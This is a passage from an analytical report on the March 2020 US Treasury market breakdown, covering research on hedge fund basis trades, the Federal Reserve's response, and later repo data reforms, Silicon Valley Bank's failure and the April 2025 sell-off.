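Officials at the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, accused hedge funds of disrupting the market. The industry denied it. BloombergQuint's *Hedge Funds Reject Central Banker Criticism on Volatility* reports that the Managed Funds Association, the industry's lobby group, paid for research by Marco Di Maggio of Harvard Business School. Di Maggio argued that hedge funds' Treasury positions were "far too small to be the main disruptive factor", according to the abstract in Finadium's *The Role of Hedge Funds in the 2020 Treasury Market Turmoil*.

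*Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2021) examined hedge funds' regulatory filings, which listed how much each fund had borrowed from each lender. The average fund that traded Treasuries lost 7 percent in March 2020.

| Study | Evidence | Size of the hedge funds' retreat | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barth and Kahn, July 2020 | Futures positions, prices and cleared repo | Futures sold short fell by $90 billion, 18 February to 17 March | Doubtful that basis trades amplified the trouble |
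| Financial Stability Board, November 2020 | Members' information, industry views and other research | Almost $90 billion of basis trades closed in March | Probably one of the causes |
| Di Maggio, 2020 | Total hedge fund positions | Too small to matter most | Not the main cause |
| Kruttli and colleagues, 2021 | Form PF, with borrowing by lender | The average fund cut its Treasury exposure by close to 20 percent | Repo lending held up |
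| Banegas and colleagues, 2021 | Form PF | $173 billion of Treasuries sold in March, $148 billion of it by likely basis traders | Large, but in line with other sellers |

The industry paid for Di Maggio's paper, which is a reason to check it, but his main conclusion is close to the Federal Reserve's view. The Fed's *Financial Stability Report*, in a passage quoted by Tooze (2020), called the evidence that hedge funds were the primary driver "weak", but accepted that they may have contributed notably.

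His argument from size is less convincing. The amount sold to dealers within a few days strained them, and most holders other than hedge funds were not selling. Hedge funds held only a little over $1 trillion of the $19.4 trillion market at the end of 2019, but Banegas and colleagues estimate that they sold $173 billion in March. That was far outside their normal monthly range, at about six standard deviations.

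Barth and Kahn use prices to argue that sales by basis traders did not cause most of the disruption. Only certain notes can be delivered to satisfy a futures contract, and basis traders want to own the one that is cheapest to deliver. If their sales had caused most of the disruption, that note should have fallen in price relative to similar notes, but it rose. Barth and Kahn suggest that dealers were more willing to buy it because they could sell it on through the futures market.

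The price evidence makes it unlikely that funds' sales overwhelmed demand for the cheapest-to-deliver notes, but it does not rule out wider harm. A dealer who buys those notes has that much less room for other Treasuries, so the sales may affect the prices of those other Treasuries. Comparing the prices of two notes cannot detect this. Barth and Kahn also acknowledge that the Federal Reserve may have stepped in before the worst effects could develop.

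In later work, OFR was more cautious about absolving hedge funds. The abstract in Finadium's *OFR: Hedge Funds and the Treasury Cash-Futures Disconnect* describes large sales of basis trades in March 2020 and says the trade could contribute to instability. *Hedge Funds and Treasury Market Price Impact*, another OFR paper, concludes that it "might be difficult to demonstrate" that hedge funds were the principal force, but that they may have amplified the price swings (as summarised in RegReport's *Paper raises questions about risks hedge funds' activities pose to financial system*, 2022).

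The studies also differ on why the funds sold. Di Maggio says banks abruptly stopped financing them in the repo market. Kruttli and colleagues find that bilateral repo lending and haircuts hardly changed, and that the more heavily regulated dealers provided a larger share of the funding. Their evidence is better on this point because it follows loans between particular funds and lenders. In a later version, *LTCM Redux?* (2024), they also report that few investors were withdrawing money, and suggest that the funds cut back because of their internal risk limits.

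In terms of the worked example, lenders mostly left the haircut at 2 percent. Losses, higher futures margins and their own caution were enough to make the funds sell heavily. A regulator who watched only for rising haircuts would have missed this.

### What the missing repo data leave uncertain

Despite the disagreements, the evidence indicates that many kinds of investor sold Treasuries at once, and that hedge funds were among the largest sellers but not the only important ones. It also indicates that dealers could not buy everything on offer, and that the Federal Reserve had to buy very large amounts to bring yields back down.

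The amount that hedge funds sold is much less certain. The funds did most of their borrowing in bilateral repo, which OFR's daily reports did not yet cover. Form PF combines a fund's Treasury securities with its Treasury futures and does not show which securities back its repo loans, so Banegas and colleagues had to work out the holdings from other entries on the form. They counted a fund as a likely basis trader if its borrowing rose and fell with its matched Treasury positions.

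The Federal Reserve's Enhanced Financial Accounts, which use another method, put the fall in hedge funds' Treasury holdings in the first quarter at about $19 billion, while Banegas and colleagues put it at $75 billion. Logan notes that an earlier release of the accounts gave $35 billion. These figures are lower than the $173 billion of sales partly because the Treasuries that funds kept rose in value. But the rise in value does not explain why two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of four.

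The timing of the sales is also uncertain, because the Form PF estimates are monthly and the market broke down and began to recover within about ten days. If funds sold most of the $173 billion before 16 March, they helped to drive yields up. If they sold much of it after 19 March, the Federal Reserve's purchases may have let them sell in an orderly way. Futures positions suggest that a good part of the selling came early, but they are only indirect evidence of sales of the notes themselves.

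With daily reports on bilateral repo, officials could have seen which notes each fund had pledged and on what terms, and watched the loans end as the funds sold. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, concluded that neither policymakers nor the public had enough information to fully determine who had been selling.

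## How the tools built after 2008 performed in March 2020

The Federal Reserve began buying Treasuries in record amounts on 13 March 2020, long before anyone could say how much each group of investors had sold. By then it had a good idea of what was wrong with the market, mostly from talking to dealers. The published stability reports, new repo data and bank stress tests, which officials had spent a decade building, contributed less.

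### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

The Federal Reserve had been monitoring hedge fund borrowing, but its assessment kept changing. In November 2018 it said that hedge fund leverage had risen by a third in two years (Neil, 2018, *Hedge fund leverage up by a third*). Six months later, in the *Leverage in the financial sector* chapter of its next *Financial Stability Report*, staff thought leverage had probably come down. In the same chapter of the November 2019 report, the last before the pandemic, the Federal Reserve put hedge fund leverage near the top of its range since 2014.

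Old data partly explain this wavering. Form PF figures reached the report three quarters late, so the leverage data in the November 2019 report stopped at the end of 2018. To fill the gap, staff used a survey of the dealers who lend to hedge funds. In September 2019 the dealers said their clients had cut leverage over the summer after raising it in the spring. They put leverage about halfway between its 2007 peak and its 2009 low, which didn't sound alarming.

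The CFTC was already publishing a more current figure, hedge funds' total positions in Treasury futures, which Barth and Kahn later used to trace the growth of the basis trade. Funds began selling futures on a large scale early in 2018, and their short positions peaked at more than $800 billion in 2019. Funds sell futures for many reasons, so this alone does not prove that they were basis trading, but it was a good reason to ask. The chapter on leverage did not mention the trade, even though one crowded strategy can grow while leverage across all hedge funds stays level.

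The Federal Reserve's *Funding risk*, another chapter of the November 2019 report, covered the other side of the same trade. Repo borrowing had grown by almost 22 percent in a year, compared with a long-run average of 8 percent. Staff explained that the government was issuing a lot of debt and investors were using repo to buy it. That was probably right, but staff didn't say which investors were borrowing or how little of their own money they had put in. In its overview, the Federal Reserve still called the total amount of debt most exposed to runs "modest".

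The same chapter correctly warned that bond mutual funds could suffer runs in times of stress, but it understated the risk from money market funds, which it described as less prone to runs than before the SEC's reforms of 2016. Assets in prime money market funds had grown from $400 billion in late 2016 to $732 billion in September 2019, and investors rushed to leave these funds again in March 2020. The chapter's claim that money market funds had become less prone to runs may still have been true, since a fund can be safer than it was in 2008 and still need rescuing.

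The report was more accurate about Treasury liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade Treasuries without moving the price. According to Central Banking's *US market liquidity deteriorated in 2019, Fed warns*, the Federal Reserve had built an index of illiquidity from bid-ask spreads, the amounts on offer at quoted prices and the effect of trades on prices. The index rose from about −2 at the start of 2019 to zero by the end of September. The 24 market contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's *Near-term risks to the financial system* named a sharp fall in liquidity as their third-biggest worry, after trade disputes and monetary policy. Some pointed out that a few dealers dominated certain markets and that high-speed trading firms tend to withdraw under stress. This fairly describes what happened six months later, although the Federal Reserve's summary of their answers does not mention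 a pandemic.

The shock in March 2020 was a surprise, but the Federal Reserve had already described several of the weaknesses it exposed, which is roughly how monitoring vulnerabilities is supposed to work. However, the Federal Reserve covered these weaknesses in separate chapters, with hedge funds under leverage, Treasury-backed repo under funding risk, and liquidity among the near-term shocks. It did not work out in any of these chapters what would happen if funds that had borrowed to buy Treasuries all had to sell them to the same few dealers.

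The Federal Reserve counted dealers' historically low leverage as a strength. Low leverage did make dealers less likely to fail, but it did not mean they had room for more Treasuries. Barth and Kahn point out that dealers' Treasury holdings had been rising since late 2018.

Officials did respond to the trouble in repo. Most of the work on the November report predated the September jump in repo rates, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019), but by the time the report came out, the New York Fed was lending regularly in the repo market and OFR was receiving daily reports on it. The leverage chapter proposed no limit on hedge fund borrowing. FSOC was the obvious body to address this, since Congress requires it to identify emerging threats and recommend responses. Its voting members unanimously approved the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Annual Report* (2019) on 4 December, but FSOC's recommendations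 do not bind regulators. On 18 February 2020, the day before share prices peaked, hedge funds still had $774 billion of Treasury futures sold short.

### What officials learned by asking

*Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 2, 2020* is the Federal Reserve's transcript of the first emergency discussion, held that evening. Logan told the committee that trading conditions in Treasuries had worsened but that markets had "remained orderly". Her staff had called the prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades. The brokers reported no unusual failures to meet margin calls and no material change in the funds' positions or leverage.

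Logan did warn that a market might stop working properly and that a large investor might take heavy losses, and both dangers turned out to be real. But her example of such an investor was the wrong kind of hedge fund. She mentioned funds that buy some shares and bet against others, not those that traded Treasuries.

The brokers' answers were accurate enough for that day. Hedge funds' short positions in Treasury futures had fallen by $25 billion, or about 3 percent, between 18 February and 3 March. They fell by another $65 billion in the next two weeks. Lenders can report that a client has missed a payment, but they are less useful for judging whether many clients would have to sell at once if prices moved. To judge that, the staff would have had to ask how large the funds' positions were and what would force the funds to reduce them.

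By the end of the following week, trading conditions were the worst since 2008, according to BloombergQuint's *When the Bond Market Turned ‘Sinister,’ Fed Raced to Fix It*. At the Sunday meeting recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, Logan said that several of the main dealers had stopped quoting prices for older Treasuries. Thomas Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, could not see why the price mechanism had failed when many people wanted Treasuries, many others wanted to sell them, and yields were very low.

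Logan said the two groups were trading different securities. Frightened investors were buying the newest issues, which are the easiest to trade, while investors who needed cash were selling older ones, so the older notes were piling up at the dealers between the two groups.

Part of this diagnosis came from dealers' response to the large three-month repo loans that the trading desk offered them on Thursday 12 March, on the theory that they would hold more Treasuries if they could finance them securely. Dealers borrowed only about $100 billion, at the low end of what Logan had expected, and trading improved only briefly. She concluded that dealers were unwilling to expand their balance sheets even with this financing.

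The desk changed course the next day. Market indicators and calls to traders showed that conditions in Treasuries, mortgage securities and commercial paper were even worse on Friday morning than on Thursday, although a rally in share prices could have suggested that the panic was easing. The desk bought $37 billion of Treasuries that day, three times its previous record, in six operations over five hours. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, told the committee that the small improvement that followed supported the diagnosis that dealers were clogged.

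Logan also listed the sellers on 15 March: managers of official reserves who wanted cash, hedge funds that faced margin calls or wanted to reduce leverage, and asset managers adjusting their portfolios. Over the following year, researchers with much better data identified the same main groups. Logan gave no amounts for any group. Officials could decide whether to buy without them, but having the amounts would have helped them decide how much to buy.

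The committee was considering buying $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage securities. Logan thought the total was probably about right but said she was not sure and that the problem could grow within days. Neel Kashkari, now president of the Minneapolis Fed, asked whether the committee should promise to buy whatever the markets needed. He was right about the scale, because by 10 June the Federal Reserve had bought more than three times the planned amount of both. The low first estimate did little lasting harm because the plan let the desk set the pace of purchases as it went.

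Contacts were a less reliable guide outside the Treasury market. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed said that her "email and phone blew up" with messages from established companies, including one with a top credit rating, that could not sell as much commercial paper as they wanted. Loretta Mester of the Cleveland Fed had heard from a large manufacturer that was renewing its paper without difficulty. Both reports were probably true, but neither could show how common the problem was. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed warned that much of what his contacts had told him was already out of date.

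The economic forecasts were also too optimistic, but the staff presented them more usefully than in September 2008. On 2 March the baseline forecast was that unemployment would stay at 3.6 percent, and in the worst alternative it reached nearly 6 percent. By 15 March the staff had a severe scenario in which unemployment was above 6.5 percent at the end of the year, and they called it "quite plausible". No private forecaster they followed closely was as pessimistic. Job losses that spring were far worse than in the severe scenario, but the committee had heard that scenario before voting, whereas in 2008 Stockton had told it that the basic outlook had not changed much.

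The Federal Reserve published its next *Financial Stability Report* on 15 May, two months after the emergency meeting. The report discussed market liquidity and companies' credit lines with banks. A report published twice a year can point out a weakness before a crisis and explain it afterwards, but it cannot help during the week when a market stops functioning.

### What the repo data showed in July

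The OFR had been collecting daily data on cleared repo for about five months when the crisis began. Barth and Kahn's analysis of the crisis appeared on 16 July 2020, four months after the large purchases started. The Bank for International Settlements had published a bulletin on the basis trade's losses on 2 April.

The OFR data did make it possible to look for signs of basis trading in hedge funds' borrowing, which nobody could have done in 2008. Hedge funds can borrow through the clearing house if a dealer sponsors them by guaranteeing their trades, and the records show exactly which security each fund pledged for each of these loans. Basis traders want notes that qualify for delivery into a futures contract, while other investors have little reason to prefer these to notes that mature slightly too early or too late to qualify.

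Before the December 2019 delivery date, the funds borrowed much more against notes just inside the range that qualified for delivery. Their largest position was in the note cheapest to deliver into the two-year contract. They had $4 billion to $4.5 billion of repo loans against it, equal to more than 10 percent of the issue. After that date, they moved into notes that qualified for the March contract. This is strong evidence that many of the funds were basis trading, and the futures figures alone could not have provided it.

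Barth and Kahn also used the data to compare the repo rate that sponsored borrowers, most of them hedge funds, paid with the rate that dealers charged one another. In the first half of March, the gap was wider than at any time since the collection began. This finding might have been useful at the time, because the Federal Reserve was lending to dealers and could influence hedge funds' borrowing costs only if the dealers passed the cheaper money on. The wide gap suggested that they were not passing all of it on.

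Someone at OFR could in principle have seen this as it happened. But with only five months of history, it would have been hard to tell how unusual the gap was. Logan did not mention the new data in her briefing on 15 March. She relied on dealers, other market contacts and market indicators. If OFR had started the collection in 2015, officials could have compared that week with several years of ordinary days.

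The funds' bilateral repo borrowing, the larger part of the picture, was missing from the data anyway. Barth and Kahn also lacked precise or frequent data on the funds' balance sheets. They could not tell how long the typical fund's loans lasted, for example, so they could not say how many funds had to renew their borrowing in the worst days of March. Unlike a fund that had borrowed until the futures delivery date, a fund that borrowed overnight could lose its repo funding in those days.

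### The stress tests and the banks

The Federal Reserve's June 2019 stress test had found that the largest banks could keep lending through a severe global recession. In its November report, the Federal Reserve noted that several large banks planned to lower their capital ratios by 1 to 2 percentage points, which would leave them somewhat weaker than when they were tested.

In March, officials relied on the banks' strength in public and in private. In the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's Press Conference Call* (2020), on the evening of 15 March, Jerome Powell said that the banks "are strong" and had plenty of capital and liquidity. According to Business Insider, several participants in that day's meeting thought that the healthy banking system set the downturn apart from 2008. The banks' strength let officials concentrate on the Treasury and commercial paper markets, because they did not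 have to spend the weekend trying to find a buyer for a failing bank.

But strong banks did not behave as regulators might have hoped when they designed the stress tests. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed told the committee that banks seemed to be hoarding capital and cash despite meeting all their requirements. He said companies were drawing on their credit lines because they feared that bankers would cut the lines first. He thought trading desks had stopped making markets either because they were averse to risk or because their banks had allocated capital badly. A stress test can show that a bank could afford to lend and trade in a crisis, but it can't show whether the bank will do so.

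The Federal Reserve wrote the recession scenario for its scheduled 2020 stress test before the pandemic. In March, Barkin said that it was impossible to know whether the economy's path would look like a V, a U, a W or an L. When the Federal Reserve published the test results in June, it added an analysis of three pandemic scenarios, which differed in how quickly the economy recovered. It then restricted banks' dividends and share buybacks. In December it tested the banks again against two new scenarios, and afterwards it loosened the restrictions.

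In this case the tests changed a decision. The June analysis gave supervisors a reason to keep capital in every large bank when no bank was obviously in trouble. The scenarios were guesses, but the precaution cost taxpayers nothing, and supervisors could reverse it if the guesses proved too pessimistic.

The banks' actual loan losses were much smaller than in the scenarios. The government sent money to households and companies, and many borrowers used it to keep paying their debts. The small losses therefore don't show that the tests had made the banks safe or that the scenarios were too harsh. Bank C from the earlier example, with capital of 35, would end a severe recession with 20 if it earned 35 and lost 50. If public support cut its losses to 15, it would end with 55. Nobody could tell from the 55 whether, without help, the bank would have lost 50 and survived or lost 80 and failed.

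The banks' condition at the start of the crisis is better evidence for the tests, because their capital was already in place on 15 March, before most of the public money arrived. However, the tests were only one of several reasons the banks had that capital.

### Programmes that were ready to use

Most of what the Federal Reserve did in the first few days required no new law and little invention. Its trading desk already bought Treasuries every month, so it could begin record purchases a day after the repo loans had less effect than hoped. The Fed's lines for lending dollars to foreign central banks were already open, so it only had to extend them, as it had in 2008.

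The strains in commercial paper were harder to address. Logan told the committee that buying Treasuries would probably not stop them, because investors were also worried about whether companies could repay. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had bought only the highest-quality commercial paper, through a special facility. Andreas Lehnert, who ran the Federal Reserve's financial stability division, explained that the lower-rated part of the market had since grown a lot and was under the most pressure. Officials could therefore start from the 2008 design but still had to decide which companies to help. Staff were working on the options on 15 March, and later that week the Federal Reserve brought back versions of its 2008 programmes for commercial paper, securities dealers and money market funds.

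Even in 2008, officials put together help for money market funds within days. The long delay that year was over bank capital, which needed a change in the law. In March 2020 the most urgent remedy was one the Federal Reserve could carry out alone.

The table compares the two episodes on the four tests of a monitor.

| | September and October 2008 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Officials had market prices and telephone calls, but no full record of who had lent to Lehman or who had sold swaps on its debt | Officials had market prices, dealer reports and new daily data on cleared repo, but not on most hedge fund borrowing |
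| **Interpretation** | The Treasury thought markets were ready for Lehman to fail, and did not foresee the run on money market funds | The trading desk identified the main sellers and the blockage at dealers within days, but not how much each group had sold |
| **Authority** | The Treasury needed Congress to pay for bank capital, and no procedure existed for closing a failed nonbank | The Federal Reserve could buy Treasuries under its existing powers, but officials had done little to limit hedge fund borrowing beforehand |
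| **Speed** | Four days from Lehman's bankruptcy to help for money market funds, and four weeks to the agreement on bank capital | One day from the disappointing repo offer to record Treasury purchases |

The improvement in authority and speed is easier to trace than the improvement in data. Logan could have given the committee much the same briefing without OFR's repo collection, but the purchases that followed the next morning required staff, trading systems and legal powers that were already in use. Better interpretation also helped, but it came largely from experienced people who knew which dealers to call and were willing to drop a theory after one bad day.

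### Why the comparison flatters 2020

In 2008 the losses were hidden inside financial firms, so lenders distrusted one another and officials had to work out which firms were insolvent. In 2020 everyone knew the shock was the pandemic. The securities that investors were struggling to sell were US government debt, which the Federal Reserve could buy without worrying about default. If those securities had been corporate bonds, the Fed would have faced a much harder choice, and the desk's fast diagnosis would have been less help in deciding what to do.

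The banks were also stronger, and Congress acted on a larger scale. Williams said on 15 March that the fiscal measures announced by then were too small to offset the downturn, but Congress passed a far bigger package later that month. Without it, more borrowers would have defaulted, and the Federal Reserve might have had to deal with weak banks as well as a broken Treasury market.

Finally, some of the people in the meeting had worked on the 2008 crisis. Bullard and Rosengren had disagreed about systemic risk in August 2008. Kashkari had helped write the Treasury's emergency memo that spring, which went unused until the autumn. On 15 March 2020, he urged his colleagues to announce a bigger number than they thought they needed, "in the spirit of trying to get ahead of things".

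## Repairs, new failures and cuts to the monitors, 2021 to 2026

March 2020 had exposed two weaknesses that officials could repair. Officials could not see most hedge fund borrowing, and dealers had run short of capacity to hold Treasuries. The repairs took more than five years. During that time, a large bank collapsed in two days, the Treasury market had another bad week, and the Treasury Department began to dismantle the office that had collected much of the new data.

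### The last part of the repo market

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) started with bilateral repo, where hedge funds did most of their borrowing. According to its *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data*, OFR ran a pilot with nine dealers in June 2022. It adopted a permanent rule in May 2024. Securities dealers began filing daily reports in December 2024, and a wider group of financial firms followed in July 2025, more than 17 years after repo lenders ran on Bear Stearns.

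For the first time, officials could add up the whole repo market from records of individual loans. The Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) puts the total at $12.6 trillion a day in the third quarter of 2025. Bilateral repo accounted for $5.0 trillion of this, cleared repo for $4.4 trillion and tri-party repo for $3.1 trillion.

In 2022 OFR had estimated the bilateral part at just over $2 trillion. The trade site Risk.net reported the new figure under the headline *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected* (NCCBR is the official abbreviation for uncleared bilateral repo). The headline overstates the surprise, because most of the loans that the second group of firms reported were in foreign currencies, and the total for the whole market was only about $700 billion above earlier estimates.

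Knowing who borrows and lends is more useful than knowing the total. *Who Participates in Repo?* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) sorts borrowers and lenders into types for the second half of 2025. The main types are listed below.

| Type of firm | Lent ($ billion) | Borrowed ($ billion) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money market funds | 2,928 | 0 | +2,928 |
| Asset managers and other funds | 610 | 121 | +489 |
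| Largest international banks | 2,517 | 2,990 | −472 |
| Main Treasury dealers | 2,832 | 3,819 | −986 |
| Hedge funds | 1,007 | 2,812 | −1,805 |

Money market funds lend much of the cash to dealers in tri-party repo, and the dealers lend it to hedge funds in bilateral repo. If investors pulled out of money market funds, as they did in 2008 and 2020, hedge funds could lose their financing even though they had never borrowed from those funds. For years, regulators had records of the tri-party loans but not of the bilateral ones.

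The new reports also corrected a worrying statistic from the pilot, in which 70 percent of bilateral repo had no haircut. In the first five months of 2025 the share was 56 percent, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Are Zero-Haircut Repos as Common as Advertised?* (2025). About half of these zero-haircut loans were between companies in the same group, which the pilot could not fully separate out. Excluding loans within a group, the share was 42 percent, but for hedge funds it was still 65 percent.

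In the basis-trade example, the fund had capital of 3 and its lender applied a haircut of 2 percent. With no haircut, the fund would have to tie up only the futures margin of 0.5, so it could hold the same position with capital of 1 and have 0.5 to spare. If the basis then widened by half a point, as before, the fund would lose half its capital instead of a sixth. It would have 0.5 left to meet a margin of 0.65 and would have to close about 23 percent of its position, compared with 6 percent for the original fund. If its lender also introduced a 2 percent haircut, it would have to close more than 80 percent.

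Some funds are safer than this arithmetic suggests. A dealer may accept a zero haircut because the fund has an offsetting position with it, which limits what the dealer could lose. OFR says it does not yet know how much repo lacks this protection.

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) also launched a public Hedge Fund Monitor in July 2024, which combines totals from the SEC, the CFTC, the Federal Reserve and the clearing house. It covers funds' size, leverage, lenders and liquidity, and OFR staff update it monthly and quarterly. Those updates are frequent enough to show borrowing building up over a year or two, as it did before 2020, but too infrequent to help in a week like the one that ended on 13 March 2020.

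### Making room at the dealers

To address dealers' limited capacity to handle trades, the SEC adopted a rule in December 2023 that will require most Treasury repo, and many purchases and sales of Treasuries, to go through a clearing house. In February 2025 it delayed the deadlines by a year, to 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repo. At the end of March 2026, Cenicola and colleagues still gave 2027 as the date for mandatory clearing.

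Clearing creates room on a dealer's balance sheet by letting the dealer cancel what it owes against what it is owed. Suppose a dealer borrows 100 overnight from a money market fund and lends 100 overnight to a hedge fund. If it deals with each fund directly, its balance sheet grows by 100, and a 5 percent leverage rule requires it to hold another 5 of capital. If both loans go through the clearing house and end on the same day, the dealer owes the clearing house 100 and the clearing house owes it 100. The two amounts cancel, so the leverage rule requires no extra capital.

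The Office of Financial Research's *How Will Central Clearing Impact the Repo Market?* (2026) estimates that if the rule had applied in the first eight months of 2025, the repo positions that the dealer subsidiaries of six of the largest US banks could not offset would have been $207 billion smaller. That is more than the $173 billion of Treasuries that hedge funds probably sold in March 2020.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because clearing shrinks a dealer's matched loans, not the pile of older notes that sellers left with dealers in 2020. It helps with that pile only by leaving dealers more capacity to hold it. Clearing can also add strain when prices swing, because the clearing house may then ask for more of the margin it collects to protect itself. Higher futures margins helped force funds to sell in March 2020. The rule would also make the financial system depend even more on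 the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation.

### Asking firms what they would do

A complete list of loans still does not show how borrowers and lenders will behave when all of them are under pressure. The Bank of England ran a system-wide exercise from 2023 to late 2024 to try to find out. Britain had gone through a crisis similar to that of March 2020 in September 2022, when a jump in UK government bond yields set off margin calls at funds that pension schemes used, and the Bank had to buy bonds to stop the forced selling.

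About 50 firms took part, including banks, hedge funds, pension funds, insurers, asset managers and clearing houses. The Bank described a severe market shock and asked each firm what it would buy, sell and borrow. It then combined the answers, worked out what they implied for the other firms, and went back to them for a second round. The Federal Reserve's annual test of bank capital has no equivalent second round.

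The most useful finding was that nonbanks expected to get through the shock partly by borrowing more in the repo market, but the banks did not expect to lend as much as the nonbanks were counting on. A regulator who spoke to only one side would have missed this mismatch, because each side's plan sounded sensible on its own.

Firms that know a regulator will read their answers may claim they would react more calmly than they would, so the answers are weak evidence of how much they would sell. The mismatch between the two groups' plans is more reliable evidence, because it doesn't depend on either group forecasting well. If one group plans to borrow money that the other doesn't plan to lend, at least one of the plans is wrong.

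In an exercise of this kind, the supervisor would have asked firm A what it would do if its haircut rose to 20 percent. A would have said it would sell the mortgage security, and the supervisor could have taken that answer to firm B.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 officials had the data and the authority to act on Silicon Valley Bank, but they acted too late. The bank served technology companies and their investors. It roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. The bonds carried almost no risk of default, but they lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day.

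A hypothetical bank, D, shows the weakness. It has deposits of 92 and capital of 8.

| Bank D's assets | Value in the accounts | Value after rates rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 20 | 20 |
| Long-term bonds | 50 | 43 |
| Loans | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **100** | **93** |
| **Capital after deposits of 92** | **8** | **1** |

Accounting rules let a bank report bonds at their original value if it intends to hold them until they are due. As long as depositors stay, D can report capital of 8 and will eventually get its 50 back. If they withdraw 40, D uses up its cash and must sell bonds to raise the other 20. It can then no longer claim that it will hold its bonds until they are due, so it must report the whole loss of 7 at once. Depositors with more than the insured amount have a strong reason to withdraw before that happens. More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance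 limit.

Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank. The review blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It also found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the problems they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in several annual examinations, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022, after most of the damage to its bonds had occurred.

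In the summer of 2008 the New York Fed could explain its inaction over Lehman by saying that it did not supervise the firm, but Barr's staff did supervise the bank. Supervisors can order a bank to limit its growth or raise capital, but Barr's staff spent months gathering evidence and giving the managers time to respond.

The review also blamed rules that the Federal Reserve had loosened after Congress in 2018 raised the size thresholds for stricter supervision. Under these rules, a growing bank had several years before the full requirements applied. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion of assets in 2021 but would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024.

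An earlier test would probably not have caught the problem, because the severe scenarios of those years were recessions in which interest rates stayed very low or fell. D's bonds rise in price in such a scenario, so the bank's greatest weakness would have looked like a strength. Critics of testing every bank against a single scenario had feared this before 2020.

Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a single member of the Board had overseen the review and called for an independent one. She and others doubted that the looser rules had mattered much. The dispute over the 2018 law is hard to settle, because stricter rules would have helped only if supervisors had enforced them. There is stronger evidence that supervisors were slow. The 31 findings were on file, and GAO also concluded that regulators had spotted problems but had not escalated them in time.

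The weekend after the run began, the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank of New York, which failed two days later. To do so, it used the systemic-risk exception that officials had first invoked for Wachovia. This meant declaring that the two banks' failures endangered the whole financial system, although the stress-test rules had treated both banks as too small to need the full test. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans against the face value of their bonds, so that they would not have to sell them at a loss as Silicon Valley Bank had.

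### The Treasury sell-off of April 2025

The new repo data had its first real test two years later. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs much higher than investors had expected. Share prices fell, and within days long-term Treasury prices were falling too. By 11 April long-term yields had risen about 0.3 percentage points, and Treasuries had become noticeably harder and more expensive to trade. These figures come from a 9 May speech published by the New York Fed, whose trading desk Roberto Perli now ran.

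Many people suspected the basis trade. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds at the heart of Treasury market turmoil*, citing a Bloomberg report, described basis traders as forced sellers. On 10 April, traders quoted in the Cyprus Mail's *Tariff fears trigger hedge fund unwind and yield spike* (2025) pointed instead to the swap spread trade, and Perli agreed with them a month later.

In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that changes with the market. The swap spread is that fixed rate minus the yield on a Treasury of the same maturity. In early 2025 many hedge funds expected the spread to rise, partly because looser capital rules might let banks hold more Treasuries. A fund bets on this by borrowing in the repo market to buy a long-term Treasury and agreeing to pay the fixed rate on a swap.

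Suppose the Treasury yields 4.5 percent and the swap rate is 3.7 percent, so the spread is −0.8 points. After the tariff news, the yield rises to 4.8 percent but the swap rate rises only to 3.9 percent, and the spread falls to −0.9. Suppose also that the bond's price drops by about 1.5 percent for every 0.1-point rise in its yield. On a position of 100, the fund loses about 4.5 on the bond and gains about 3 on the swap. If it put up capital of 2, the net loss of about 1.5 wipes out three quarters of it. The fund will probably sell the bond, which pushes the yield up further.

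Perli's case for this explanation relied mainly on prices, and anyone with a trading screen could have followed most of the evidence. Swap spreads fell just as the selling grew, which would have hurt this trade in particular. In the extract in Finadium's *Fed's Perli* (2025), he says repo rates stayed within their recent range even at the worst moment. Finadium adds in its headline that there was no sign of a basis trade sell-off.

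There is little public evidence that the repo data sped up the diagnosis. The Cyprus Mail's report put hedge funds' repo borrowing at $2.5 trillion, but that figure, from OFR, was for the previous December. The Federal Reserve's stability report that April noted that hedge funds had unwound some positions but, for lack of data, gave little detail on the amounts, according to MNI's *Treasury Market Trading Stayed Orderly In April*. By then, dealers had been filing daily reports on bilateral repo for four months. Officials may have used them in private, but if they did, the Federal Reserve did not include the results in its published account of the episode.

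In August 2025, OFR used the new reports to show that haircuts had held steady through the April swings. This took four months, as long as its first analysis of March 2020 had taken, but the evidence was much better. After March 2020, researchers had to wait for hedge funds' quarterly filings to find out whether lenders had raised haircuts, and they published their findings in 2021. In 2025, OFR had daily records of the loans themselves.

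Repo data alone could not have identified the swap spread trade. They show that a fund borrowed against a long-term Treasury, but not whether it also held a swap or a futures contract. To tell the two strategies apart, an analyst has to match the repo records with derivatives records that other regulators hold. In July 2023 OFR launched a shared computing platform, the Joint Analysis Data Environment, where staff from all of FSOC's agencies could work on such combined data. OFR shut it down during the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September 2025.

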